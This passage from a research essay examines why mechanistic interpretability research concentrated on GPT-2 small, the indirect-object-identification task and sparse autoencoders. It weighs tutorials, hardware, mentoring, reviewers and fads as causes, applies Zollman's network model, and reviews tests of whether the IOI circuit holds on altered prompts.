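The available counts of methods suggest more variety. In the 140 mechanistic papers on syntax, Graichen and colleagues found more than 80 specific methods. The most frequent were probing and behavioural tests, which compare a model's outputs on controlled sentences. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened on the model at all, so activation patching, which is an intervention, can't have been the main method in more than about a fifth of them. The long list of methods doesn't rule out concentration, because most of them could have been used only once, but patching was clearly not the standard method in this literature.

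*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) looked at a different method, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It collected 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal and used a language model to classify them from excerpts. Twenty of the papers (7.2%) treated the written reasoning as the explanation itself, and another 81 (29.3%) made it one part of their method. These papers presumably relied on models larger than GPT-2 small, which is too weak to reason usefully in writing. However, the sample covers interpretability in general, and a paper that only reads a model's written reasoning is not mechanistic in the sense used here.

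Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed studies of sparse autoencoders and counted them by year and main topic. They collected 199 records, merged five duplicate pairs and kept the 138 studies that fitted their scope. The 2026 count stops at 12 October.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for studying features | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 33 |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
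| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| All studies | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 | 138 |

The largest topic has 24% of the studies, and the effective number of topics is 6.4 out of a possible 8, so people who used this one method were working on quite different problems. Studies on different topics could still share tasks and models, though. A study of dictionary design, for example, could test its dictionaries on GPT-2 small. The survey's public register has a field for each study's model, so somebody could check how much the models varied.

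Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the bottom row as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025. They also searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, which helps to explain why 2023 has only one entry. They add that their map of the studies does not establish how common any kind of research is across the field. It also can't show what fraction of interpretability research used sparse autoencoders, because the survey left out nearly all the research that didn't use them.

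At least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries, and building new ones was not their main contribution. Ready-made releases such as Bloom's made this work much easier. By contrast, at most 14 studies in the survey traced how one feature depends on another, which is the closest that sparse-autoencoder research comes to finding circuits.

### Tasks

IOI's dominance is clearest in research on automated circuit-finding, which is meant to replace the slow manual search that Wang and colleagues carried out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an early method, ACDC. It treats the model as a network of connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes an activation from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. In one test on GPT-2 small, ACDC kept nine attention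 heads, all of them among the 26 in the published IOI circuit. This was good evidence that the method finds real parts of the circuit, though it missed the other 17 heads.

Later methods were also tested on IOI. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used 25 IOI sentences to search for the circuit and another 100 to evaluate the result. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 IOI sentences before looking for circuits in it.

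Papers were still using IOI in 2026. In February, *IBCircuit* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2 with IOI and the greater-than task, choosing both for a fair comparison with earlier results. That same month, *Certified Circuits* (2026) used GPT-2 small for its language experiments, on those two tasks and a harder version of IOI. In May, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used IOI after removing the few prompts that the model got wrong. In September, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its successes. For IOI, it used GPT-2 small, with 13,000 prompts for finding circuits and 10,884 for scoring them.

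*CircuitKIT* (July 2026), a software toolkit, describes IOI as "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature". It ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the heads they found with Wang and colleagues' classes. All six algorithms fitted comfortably in memory only at that model size.

The task most often studied alongside IOI in these papers was greater-than, which was also first studied in GPT-2 small. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also used the docstring task, in which a model continues the documentation of a Python function. Researchers first studied that circuit in a four-layer model made only of attention heads, so it did bring in a different model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how much circuits vary with the data and settings used to find them. It calls IOI, greater-than and subject-verb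 agreement "standard interpretability tasks" and GPT-2 small a "foundational" benchmark, and notes that the original papers on ACDC and two later methods used that model.

These papers show that IOI on GPT-2 small remained a standard test for at least three years after ACDC. They can't show what proportion of circuit-finding papers used it, because the list includes only papers that did. The list also mixes two kinds of use. Wang and colleagues wanted to understand IOI itself, whereas *CircuitKIT* used it to check that its code worked before anyone applied the code to something else. Counting the two alike would exaggerate how much of the field's attention went to a single sentence pattern. The second kind still matters for measuring monoculture, because a mistake in the published circuit could make a good algorithm look bad in every paper that uses that circuit as an answer key.

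Researchers also studied IOI in other kinds of model. Sawant and Krejčí describe IOI experiments on Mamba, an architecture without attention heads, and on a one-layer model with only two heads. Work on IOI was therefore less concentrated by model than by task.

### Newer models alongside GPT-2 small

Circuit researchers mostly used newer models alongside GPT-2 small rather than in place of it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used GPT-2 small and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It ran IOI on both models but greater-than only on GPT-2 small, because Llama's tokenizer didn't suit that task. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how models choose between a remembered fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt. It kept that study's models, GPT-2 small and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and added the 8-billion-parameter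 Llama 3.1.

Méloux and colleagues added two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 to see whether their findings held on a larger, modern architecture. But to save computation, they ran their most computationally demanding experiment, which measured the exact effect of every connection on every prompt, only on GPT-2 small and IOI. GPT-2 small is one of three models in the study, but it accounts for a larger share of the evidence than that count suggests.

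In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the clearest deliberate attempt to widen the choice of tasks. Their benchmark compares interpretability methods on a common set of four tasks and five models. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not. One asks for the colour of an object just described in the prompt, and the other uses school science questions, in an easy and a harder set. Mueller and colleagues warned that if everyone studies the same tasks, methods can improve on those tasks without getting better in general.

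Four of the models are ordinary language models, which the benchmark's makers picked for their prominence in the field and to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities. They trained the fifth to contain a known IOI circuit so that they could score methods against it. The table gives the percentage of public test questions that each of the four ordinary models answered correctly.

| Model | IOI | Object colour | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, harder |
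|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-2 small | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

In this benchmark, GPT-2 small does well on IOI and fails at every other task. Mueller and colleagues point out that a model should generally be able to do a task before it makes sense to ask how it does it, so choosing GPT-2 small rules out most of the tasks. A researcher studying IOI could switch to another model without much difficulty, because all four models do the task reasonably well, and Qwen does it best.

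Sparse-autoencoder research seems to have moved further from GPT-2 small. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of models analysed with the method. It begins with toy models in 2022 and by late 2024 includes GPT-2, a small Pythia, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Shu and colleagues present these as representative examples, so the timeline shows the range of models but not how often researchers used each one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several later studies only by their results on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. Newer models therefore probably replaced GPT-2 small in at least some of this work.

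### Newcomers' projects

None of these counts separates newcomers from experienced researchers, and most exclude the places where a newcomer's first project is likely to appear. Graichen and colleagues left out blog posts and master's and doctoral theses. The count of 100 papers in 2025 covers three venues, and the sparse-autoencoder survey drew mainly on conferences and preprints. Many first projects never become papers. A student may learn something from a weekend spent on IOI but have no reason to publish the result.

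This could bias the picture in either direction. Papers usually have to offer something new and practice projects don't, so unpublished work may stick more closely to the tutorials' defaults. But a beginner who isn't trying to beat an earlier method has less need for IOI as a common test and can pick a task out of curiosity. The gendered-pronoun project that *The Story is Not the Science* cites still used GPT-2 small but changed the task, though one project isn't enough to show which effect is stronger.

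Complete project lists would be much better evidence. Possible sources include hackathon submissions, final projects from ARENA, and work by participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. Researchers would need to count unfinished projects too, record each project's main model, task and method separately, and mark projects that used GPT-2 small only as a check. They would also need a matching sample of experienced researchers' work from the same years. The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If 50 out of 100 randomly chosen projects used GPT-2 small, the true share would probably be between 40% and 60%.

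Without such a count, published papers are a reasonable guide only to the work of newcomers who took up circuit-finding. Research in that area routinely used IOI on GPT-2 small as a test, so newcomers who developed a new method had good reason to use it too. Published work on sparse autoencoders, probes and written reasoning is too varied to support a guess about which model or task most newcomers in those areas used.

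## Whether tutorials caused the concentration

Circuit-finding papers and tutorials used the same model and task, but that alone doesn't show that the tutorials led anyone to choose them. Tutorial writers and researchers could both have been following the IOI paper or saving on hardware. Each possible cause would produce a slightly different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
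| Tutorials | People who learned from them keep to their defaults more than similar people who didn't, and switch models when the tutorials do |
| Limited computing power | People without good hardware use small models, but not always the same one |
| Few open models | The work spreads out as companies release more models |
| Comparison with earlier results | IOI on GPT-2 small lasts longest in papers that test new methods, including those by experienced researchers |
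| Reviewers' expectations | Published papers use the standard tests more often than unpublished projects do |
| Laboratories' agendas | Topics change soon after a leading laboratory announces a result or changes direction |
| A few mentors | People with the same mentor work on similar topics, and move on when the mentor does |

Several causes can operate at once, and the choice of model may have a different cause from the choice of task or method. A hardware shortage, for example, would lead people to use small models, but it wouldn't explain why they test those models on sentences about John and Mary.

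### The order of events

Nanda's library TransformerLens, formerly called EasyTransformer, is older than the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in a copy of it, which they released as *Easy-Transformer*. The notes that come with their code recommend that people interested in the field use TransformerLens instead, and point to a demo that repeats some of the paper's experiments. The guides for beginners came next, according to the dates on Nanda's blog page *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

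| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Nanda releases EasyTransformer |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues publish the IOI paper |
| 21 and 25 December 2022 | Nanda publishes a glossary, then the beginners' guide |
| 31 January 2023 | Nanda publishes the hackathon guide |
| 2023 | The ACDC paper on automated circuit-finding and the first two papers on SAEs in language models appear |
| 2024 | Bloom releases SAEs for GPT-2 small, and Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope |
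| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it is giving SAEs lower priority |
| September 2025 | Nanda's new guide lists SAEs among four techniques to learn |

Wang and colleagues can't have got their task from a tutorial that replicates their paper. They also had their own reason for choosing GPT-2 small, which was an ambitious model to study at the time. Much of the circuit research in early 2022 used toy models trained on artificial problems, and they wanted to find out whether the same approach would work on a real language model.

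The dates are less helpful for explaining later work on IOI. The beginners' guide came out less than two months after the paper, so almost everyone who later worked on IOI could have read both. Copied code would be better evidence. Nanda encouraged learners to paste from the IOI notebook, so searching the code of later projects for its functions would at least show which ones started from the tutorial, although some of the researchers might have chosen IOI anyway.

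The order of events is clearer for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The guides of 2022 and early 2023 came out before the first two papers on SAEs in language models, and in July 2024 Nanda gave the old problem list's lack of SAEs as one reason not to rely on it. By then, many people were working on them. Later tutorials and Bloom's release didn't start the boom in SAE research, though they probably added to it.

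Publishing the method wasn't enough to make it popular either. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda mentioned a 2021 paper that had already used the technique, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as senior author. Facebook's AI laboratory did not continue the work, and the method became popular only after the two papers in 2023.

### Computing power and the supply of models

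Low computing requirements affect who enters the field as well as what they study. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability is easy to get into without much computing power, and that this had drawn in many people. Someone who chose the field partly for that reason will probably start with a small model regardless of what the tutorials recommend.

The best evidence on model size comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). It took 184 papers from Ferrando and colleagues' survey and recorded the largest open model each paper studied, along with that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects where guessing scores about 25%. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. A small group of papers used models that scored 70% or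 more.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable models can't be the only reason, and suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be holding researchers back. They say a laboratory with high-end graphics processors can study models with up to 70 billion parameters. For larger models, it has to split the model across several machines and adapt the experiment's code to the split. Just running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of graphics memory.

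Those obstacles are real, but they can't explain why somebody would use GPT-2 small instead of a model three or four times its size. The survey didn't ask researchers why they chose their models. A team with plenty of hardware would still count toward the 60.6% if it used a small model to compare its method with earlier IOI results. The figure also includes models many times larger than GPT-2 small that scored below 40%.

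Hardware therefore explains why newcomers preferred small models much better than it explains why they preferred GPT-2 small. Cunningham and colleagues did most of their SAE research on small Pythia models, which also need little computing power. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters did better on IOI than GPT-2 small. Newcomers who stayed with GPT-2 small after such models came out must have had another reason, such as the notebooks, the published results or the ready-made SAEs.

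The explanation that newcomers had few models to choose from has the same weakness. There were fewer good small models in 2022 than in 2025, and Nanda switched his research recommendation to Qwen3 once it existed. But the 2025 guide still suggested GPT-2 small for practice. If a shortage of alternatives had been the main reason for using GPT-2 small, the practice recommendation should have changed too.

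Some of the engineering obstacles came from the community's earlier choices. When Neuronpedia began accepting SAEs from other researchers, Bloom, who helped run the site, told them the wait would be about one or two weeks. It would depend partly on whether their SAEs came from a new model or from GPT-2 small, which the site already supported. A newcomer in a hurry therefore had a good reason to use GPT-2 small even without having read a tutorial, but only because others had used it first.

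University groups that never relied on these tutorials would make a useful comparison. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, may be one such group. Their library, NNsight, can run experiments on a shared service that keeps large models loaded. In their worked example, they raise the activity of three neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 so that it completes "The truth is the" with the opposite meaning, as in "lie".

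However, these researchers were insiders. They included Samuel Marks, whom Bloom recommended for questions about building circuits from SAE features, and Aaron Mueller, who led the benchmark that included IOI. They had also created unusually good access to large models for themselves. Their choice of Llama fits the hardware explanation, but it can't show what researchers with ordinary hardware and no tutorials do.

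Comparing beginners who learned different libraries might be a better test. TransformerLens's introduction uses GPT-2 small and IOI, while NNsight's example uses Llama and a different task. If these defaults strongly influence which models beginners use, those who happened to learn NNsight first should use Llama more often than those who started with TransformerLens, even for projects that would run on a laptop. The comparison would have to exclude people who picked NNsight because they already wanted a large model.

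### BERT before these tutorials

Researchers had concentrated on one language model before, without Nanda's guides. In February 2020, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, a Google model then less than two years old. The survey covered only BERT, so its total can't show what share of research BERT took up, but Graichen and colleagues' later count of papers on syntax suggests that the share was large.

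Rogers and colleagues attribute the interest in BERT to its performance. It had set records on numerous benchmarks and was "still a must-have baseline", but nobody could say why it worked so well. They add that models of this kind were too large for most researchers to experiment with training, which helps explain why so many studied the finished one. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) gives a similar reason for its choice. Models based on BERT led the leaderboards for two major language benchmarks, and the mechanisms behind their performance were unclear.

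This is good evidence that a field can become concentrated without TransformerLens or ARENA. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, because people had different reasons for studying that model. They studied BERT because it was among the best models of its time and other researchers were building on it. GPT-2 small was far behind the best models in 2022, and people studied it mostly because it was convenient. Tutorials make a model more convenient to study.

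BERT also had convenient resources. Google and Hugging Face distributed many versions of it, and Rogers and colleagues describe a growing number of tools for visualising attention. Many studies used those attention patterns. Rogers and colleagues attribute this method's popularity to the idea that an attention weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts when the model processes another. Researchers were already disputing that idea in 2019. Easy tools with intuitive output may have attracted people to a doubtful method, much as critics say the later tutorials did. So the BERT research shows that concentration can happen without these tutorials, but free resources may still have contributed to it.

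### Earlier results and reviewers

The explanation with the most direct support is that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues gave this as their reason for using IOI, and *IBCircuit* gives a similar one. These stated reasons may be incomplete, since a researcher who picked IOI because they already had the code would probably still write "for comparison" in the paper.

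The effect of tutorials is hard to separate from pressure by reviewers. A "must-have baseline" is partly one that readers will complain about if it is missing. In a 2025 guide, Nanda warns newcomers that nobody will believe their work if they don't know the baselines everyone will ask about. But reviewers can push people away from a familiar task, too. Nanda says in the same guide that the bar for a new contribution on circuits has risen, and that just finding another circuit is no longer enough.

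Together, these two pressures would keep IOI in use as a test while making it less attractive as a subject of study. The later papers roughly fit this pattern, since they mostly used IOI to check new methods. Some major conferences publish their reviews, so reviewers' influence could be measured by counting how often they asked for results on IOI or GPT-2 small and how often they asked for a larger model instead.

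Newcomers who weren't proposing a method had little reason to choose IOI for the sake of comparison, but Nanda's problem list gave them another reason. Its easiest problems on circuits in real language models were extensions of the IOI paper. Tutorials therefore most plausibly influenced the choice of task in first projects, for which there are no good counts.

### Fads, laboratories and mentors

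Nanda's 2025 guide has a different account of why people crowd together. It says the field often has fads, which are lines of research that become very popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limitations and then lose their following. Nanda names three of them:

- Toy models trained on artificial tasks, including Nanda's own research on modular addition. Researchers now know that such models are sometimes interpretable, and Nanda doubts that more detailed findings about them would carry over to real ones.
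- Finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, as in the IOI paper. Nanda still thinks the techniques are worth learning, but says that researchers who had found a circuit often had no obvious next step. The heads and layers in it didn't each have a single clear meaning, and there were no tools for looking further.
- Small improvements to SAEs, and papers that simply apply them to one more thing. Nanda had been involved in some of these too, and thought in 2025 that this fad was nearly over.

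Nanda often sees newcomers working on the older topics, because they catch up by reading the literature and may not realise that experienced researchers have moved on. This suggests newcomers' work would concentrate on what was popular a year or two earlier. Tutorials could easily lengthen the delay, because a notebook stays online after its author loses interest in the topic. TransformerLens still had demos on modular addition and IOI long after both had gone out of fashion. But Nanda blames the literature in general, and gives no figures for how many newcomers are affected.

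The fads are harder to attribute to tutorials. Nanda's guides used GPT-2 small as the practice model from 2022 to 2025, while the popular topic moved from toy models to circuits and then to SAEs. A practice model that stayed the same can't explain those shifts, so their causes must have been things that changed at about the same time, such as new results, laboratory announcements and the interests of prominent researchers.

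In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of SAEs' rapid rise in popularity to the "charisma" of Nanda, a prominent researcher, and the number of "excitable young people" Nanda was mentoring. The post also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic turned up one SAE feature until its chatbot kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. To Garriga-Alonso, the boom seemed to turn when Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was disappointed with SAEs and was moving to probes.

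Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, was well placed to hear what others were saying but admits not following the excitement at its peak in 2024. The post has no count of who wrote the SAE papers or who had mentored them. Its turning point also can't be used to distinguish the influence of mentors from that of laboratories, because Nanda is both a mentor and the head of the Google DeepMind team that made the announcement.

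Nanda's own account agrees with parts of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda described SAEs as a craze that lasted most of 2024 and said the field had put too much effort into them. Nanda also described the marketing of research as a hobby and said several other interpretability researchers were good at it. When the Google DeepMind team scaled back its SAE research, Nanda deliberately made the announcement slightly provocative to help the field change direction. Nanda evidently expected one blog post to influence what many people worked on.

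The interview also gives reasons that don't depend on any one person. Nanda thinks many people find the subject fascinating. Most of them hear about research through its most exciting examples, often on Twitter, where Nanda reckons 95% of readers never get past the first post in a thread. In a young field, researchers also prefer projects they expect to make progress on. Bloom partly agreed with a commenter who called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because it was easy to analyse, and other people might have chosen it for the same reason even if nobody had written a notebook.

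Laboratories influenced newcomers' methods more than their use of GPT-2 small. Anthropic's researchers wrote one of the first two SAE papers, and Nanda based the main features of TransformerLens on Anthropic's internal tool Garcon. But Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer model for that paper, and Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's commercial model. A newcomer who copied the leading laboratories closely would have had no reason to use GPT-2 small.

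### Mentoring and tutorials

Nanda wrote many of the tutorials and mentored many newcomers, so either could explain a project that reflects Nanda's interests. The programmes also overlap. StefanHex wrote the 50-line TransformerLens tutorial as part of the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, the mentoring programme, and sent readers who were new to transformers to Nanda's guide. Bloom went through both ARENA and MATS before releasing the SAEs that made GPT-2 small more convenient for others. Many newcomers had both tutorials and mentors, which makes it hard to separate them into two groups.

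Tutorials and mentors probably affect different decisions. A notebook supplies a model, prompts and working code, while a mentor can suggest the question and tell the newcomer when to give up on it. Nanda's 2025 guide advises beginners to extend a paper or get an idea from a mentor rather than worry about having good ideas yet. It also suggests trying to learn a mentor's research taste by imitation. A newcomer who follows this advice will end up with interests like the mentor's, as intended.

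A mentor reaches far fewer people. In 2025 Nanda was taking on about eight MATS participants every six months, or about 16 a year, in a field that the interviewer said might include hundreds of people. But Lamsiyah and colleagues dated only 18 of the SAE studies in their survey to 2024. If Nanda had a similar number of participants that year and many of them worked on SAEs, they could have written a noticeable share of the early papers. Checking the names on those 18 studies against lists of past participants would take a few hours.

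The mentoring programme was important to SAE research even when Nanda wasn't the mentor. According to Nanda, Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper was a MATS project supervised by Lee Sharkey. In that case, mentoring produced one of the two papers that started the boom, well before there were tutorials on the method. The paper studied Pythia models, so having a mentor didn't have to mean using GPT-2 small.

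The speed at which research choices changed is another clue to their cause. Mentors can change their advice within a week, whereas a tutorial can attract readers for years without revision. SAEs became a craze and lost much of their appeal within about two years, which looks more like the influence of mentors, laboratories and publicity than of tutorials. GPT-2 small and IOI remained in use from 2022 to 2026, through several changes of fashion. Tutorials would explain that persistence, but so would the need for comparable results.

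A fairer test could compare applicants whom a mentor narrowly accepted to the mentoring programme with those the same mentor narrowly rejected. The two groups would be similar in ability, and most applicants in both would probably have done the same tutorials. If the accepted applicants went on to work on the mentor's favourite topics and the rejected ones did not, mentoring would be the likely cause. If both groups kept using GPT-2 small, the cause would have to be something they shared, such as the tutorials or the cost of hardware.

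### Zollman's model of scientists who settle too early

Sensible, honest researchers can all settle on the wrong option because they share results so well. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this could happen in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a simple model in which four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know exactly how well the old one works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each begins with a different degree of confidence that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever seems more promising.

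Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who sees both results changes their confidence from $p$ to $p'$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2.$$

| Researcher | Confidence before | First choice | Confidence after seeing both results |
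|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old treatment | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old treatment | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New treatment | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New treatment | 0.46 |

All four are now below 0.5, so nobody uses the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this outcome isn't rare. If D had seen only D's own result, D's confidence would have fallen to about 0.56. D would have kept testing the new treatment and might have found that it was better.

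Zollman then ran computer simulations of larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. The third was a ring plus one person in contact with all the others. The plain ring settled on the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and found that those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable. A run of bad luck in a sparse network misleads only a few people, and the rest go on collecting evidence.

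If the model applies to interpretability, a field where everybody reads the same posts within days could give up on a good method too soon. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found the result fragile (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the new treatment's rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

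Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal; otherwise it just slows everyone down.

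One part of the original result did hold up across the models that Rosenstock and colleagues considered. A community does better if its members disagree for a while, so that somebody keeps testing each option. They point out that a community can achieve this without hiding results, for example by having some stubborn or exploratory researchers, or by demanding more data before accepting a conclusion. In a later review of such models, Zollman (2025) also says that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

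Interpretability fits the narrow conditions in some ways. Its methods are hard to tell apart because researchers often lack a good measure of success. Nanda's example is an SAE that preserves 90% of a model's performance, which doesn't show whether the SAE is good enough for any particular purpose. The field was also tiny at first. The 80,000 Hours interviewer thought only a handful of people had worked on it five years before the interview. By 2025 the field had hundreds of people, so Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that the danger from sharing too much should have shrunk.

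The simulation matches real research poorly in other ways. Simulated researchers see all of their neighbours' results, good and bad, whereas real ones often see a selection of successes. Real researchers also choose among many methods, and for reasons besides which one seems best, including a mentor's interests and the cost of hardware.

The SAE boom is close to the opposite of the case that worried Zollman. Researchers rushed to the new method and learned its weaknesses by using it. In Zollman's model, a group that wrongly favours the new treatment keeps producing evidence about it and always corrects itself in the end. The group errs permanently when it abandons a new option after a few bad results. That fits the retreat from SAEs better than the boom, since many people lost interest after one prominent team reported disappointing results. Garriga-Alonso thinks they overcorrected. If so,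 the people still improving SAEs are doing what D should have done.

The model is less relevant to tutorials, because it is about how scientists share results, and a tutorial mostly affects where they begin. Zollman gave the simulated researchers random starting beliefs, which guaranteed some variety. If all four medical researchers had instead read the same guide and started with a confidence of 0.49 in the new treatment, none of them would ever have tried it. They would have had no results on it to share, so how they shared results would have made no difference.

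## Whether findings on GPT-2 small held on other prompts and models

A shared starting point does little harm if the findings made there also hold on other prompts and models. Critics doubted that findings about IOI in GPT-2 small would, and researchers have since run a fair number of relevant experiments.

### The critics' complaint

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers kept avoiding problems an engineer would care about. The field's best-known papers studied simple tasks such as IOI and modular addition, and mostly didn't explain why they had picked them. Casper worried that this amounted to cherry-picking, since a researcher who is free to choose any task can keep looking until they find one with a neat mechanism. The tasks were also so easy that a person could guess the solution in advance, whereas engineers use neural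 networks for problems whose solutions nobody knows how to write down.

Casper accepted that GPT-2 small was not a toy model but objected to the sentences used in the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues' account has, in outline, three steps: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the three steps would output Alice. GPT-2 small correctly predicted Charlie, so the three steps don't describe what it does with that passage.

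Casper objected to how much of the field exploratory work took up, not to the work itself. Others replied that toy problems let researchers test immature methods with few resources, and that scientists have often solved a simple version of a problem before the real one.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites Casper on weak evaluation and adds that many studies examine how a model chooses a single next token, while people use language models to write long answers. The paper considers such settings useful as controlled testbeds but warns that the insights may not transfer to realistic ones. It also compares interpretability with mainstream machine learning, which moved from recognising handwritten digits to harder benchmarks as it matured. Potts (2025) calls for a similar move in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urging colleagues to analyse problems that matter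 instead of only toy problems that they hope somebody else will build on.

Part of this complaint is about usefulness, which no experiment on GPT-2 small could settle. But researchers can test whether findings on GPT-2 small hold for other sentences and other models.

### Sentences that should break the circuit

Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small makes more errors when a prompt repeats both names, but they hadn't tested the circuit on such prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on two variants. The first inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink. The second also inserts a sentence in which Mary sits on a bench, so the right name appears three times and the wrong one twice. Under the three-step rule, the model should have no basis for choosing between the names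 in the first variant and should choose John in the second.

They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference in the full model, then in the published circuit with the rest of the model disabled.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

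GPT-2 small still preferred the right name, by a factor of about eight on the first variant and a little over three on the second. Surprisingly, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Faithfulness means matching the full model, so a faithfulness score of 2.59 is bad.

Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to how the circuit is tested. To run the circuit by itself, a researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. The published circuit has only one route from the prompt into the duplicate-token heads, and it starts at the second "John". This restriction does no harm on a standard prompt, where only John is named twice, but on the new prompts it removes the evidence that Mary is named twice as well. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about John alone, and the name movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their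 label for the subject's second mention. For example, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to John more than twice as much as to Mary.

They then used Wang and colleagues' path patching to search for the circuit again on the new prompts, and found the same 26 heads. The only new connections came from the extra mentions of Mary, which added 10 to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. With these connections, the circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference.

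The list of heads held up much better than the three-step summary of what they do. When both names appear twice, the model has to suppress one of them, and word order affects the result. On the first variant, the logit difference was 2.83 when the right name came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the wrong one did. An early previous-token head seems partly responsible, because it attends mainly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues left the rest of the explanation for later work.

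Their prompts also have the same two people and almost the same wording as the originals. Casper's birthday passage has a third person and depends on knowing who gets presents on a birthday. The 26 heads might have little to do with how the model completes it.

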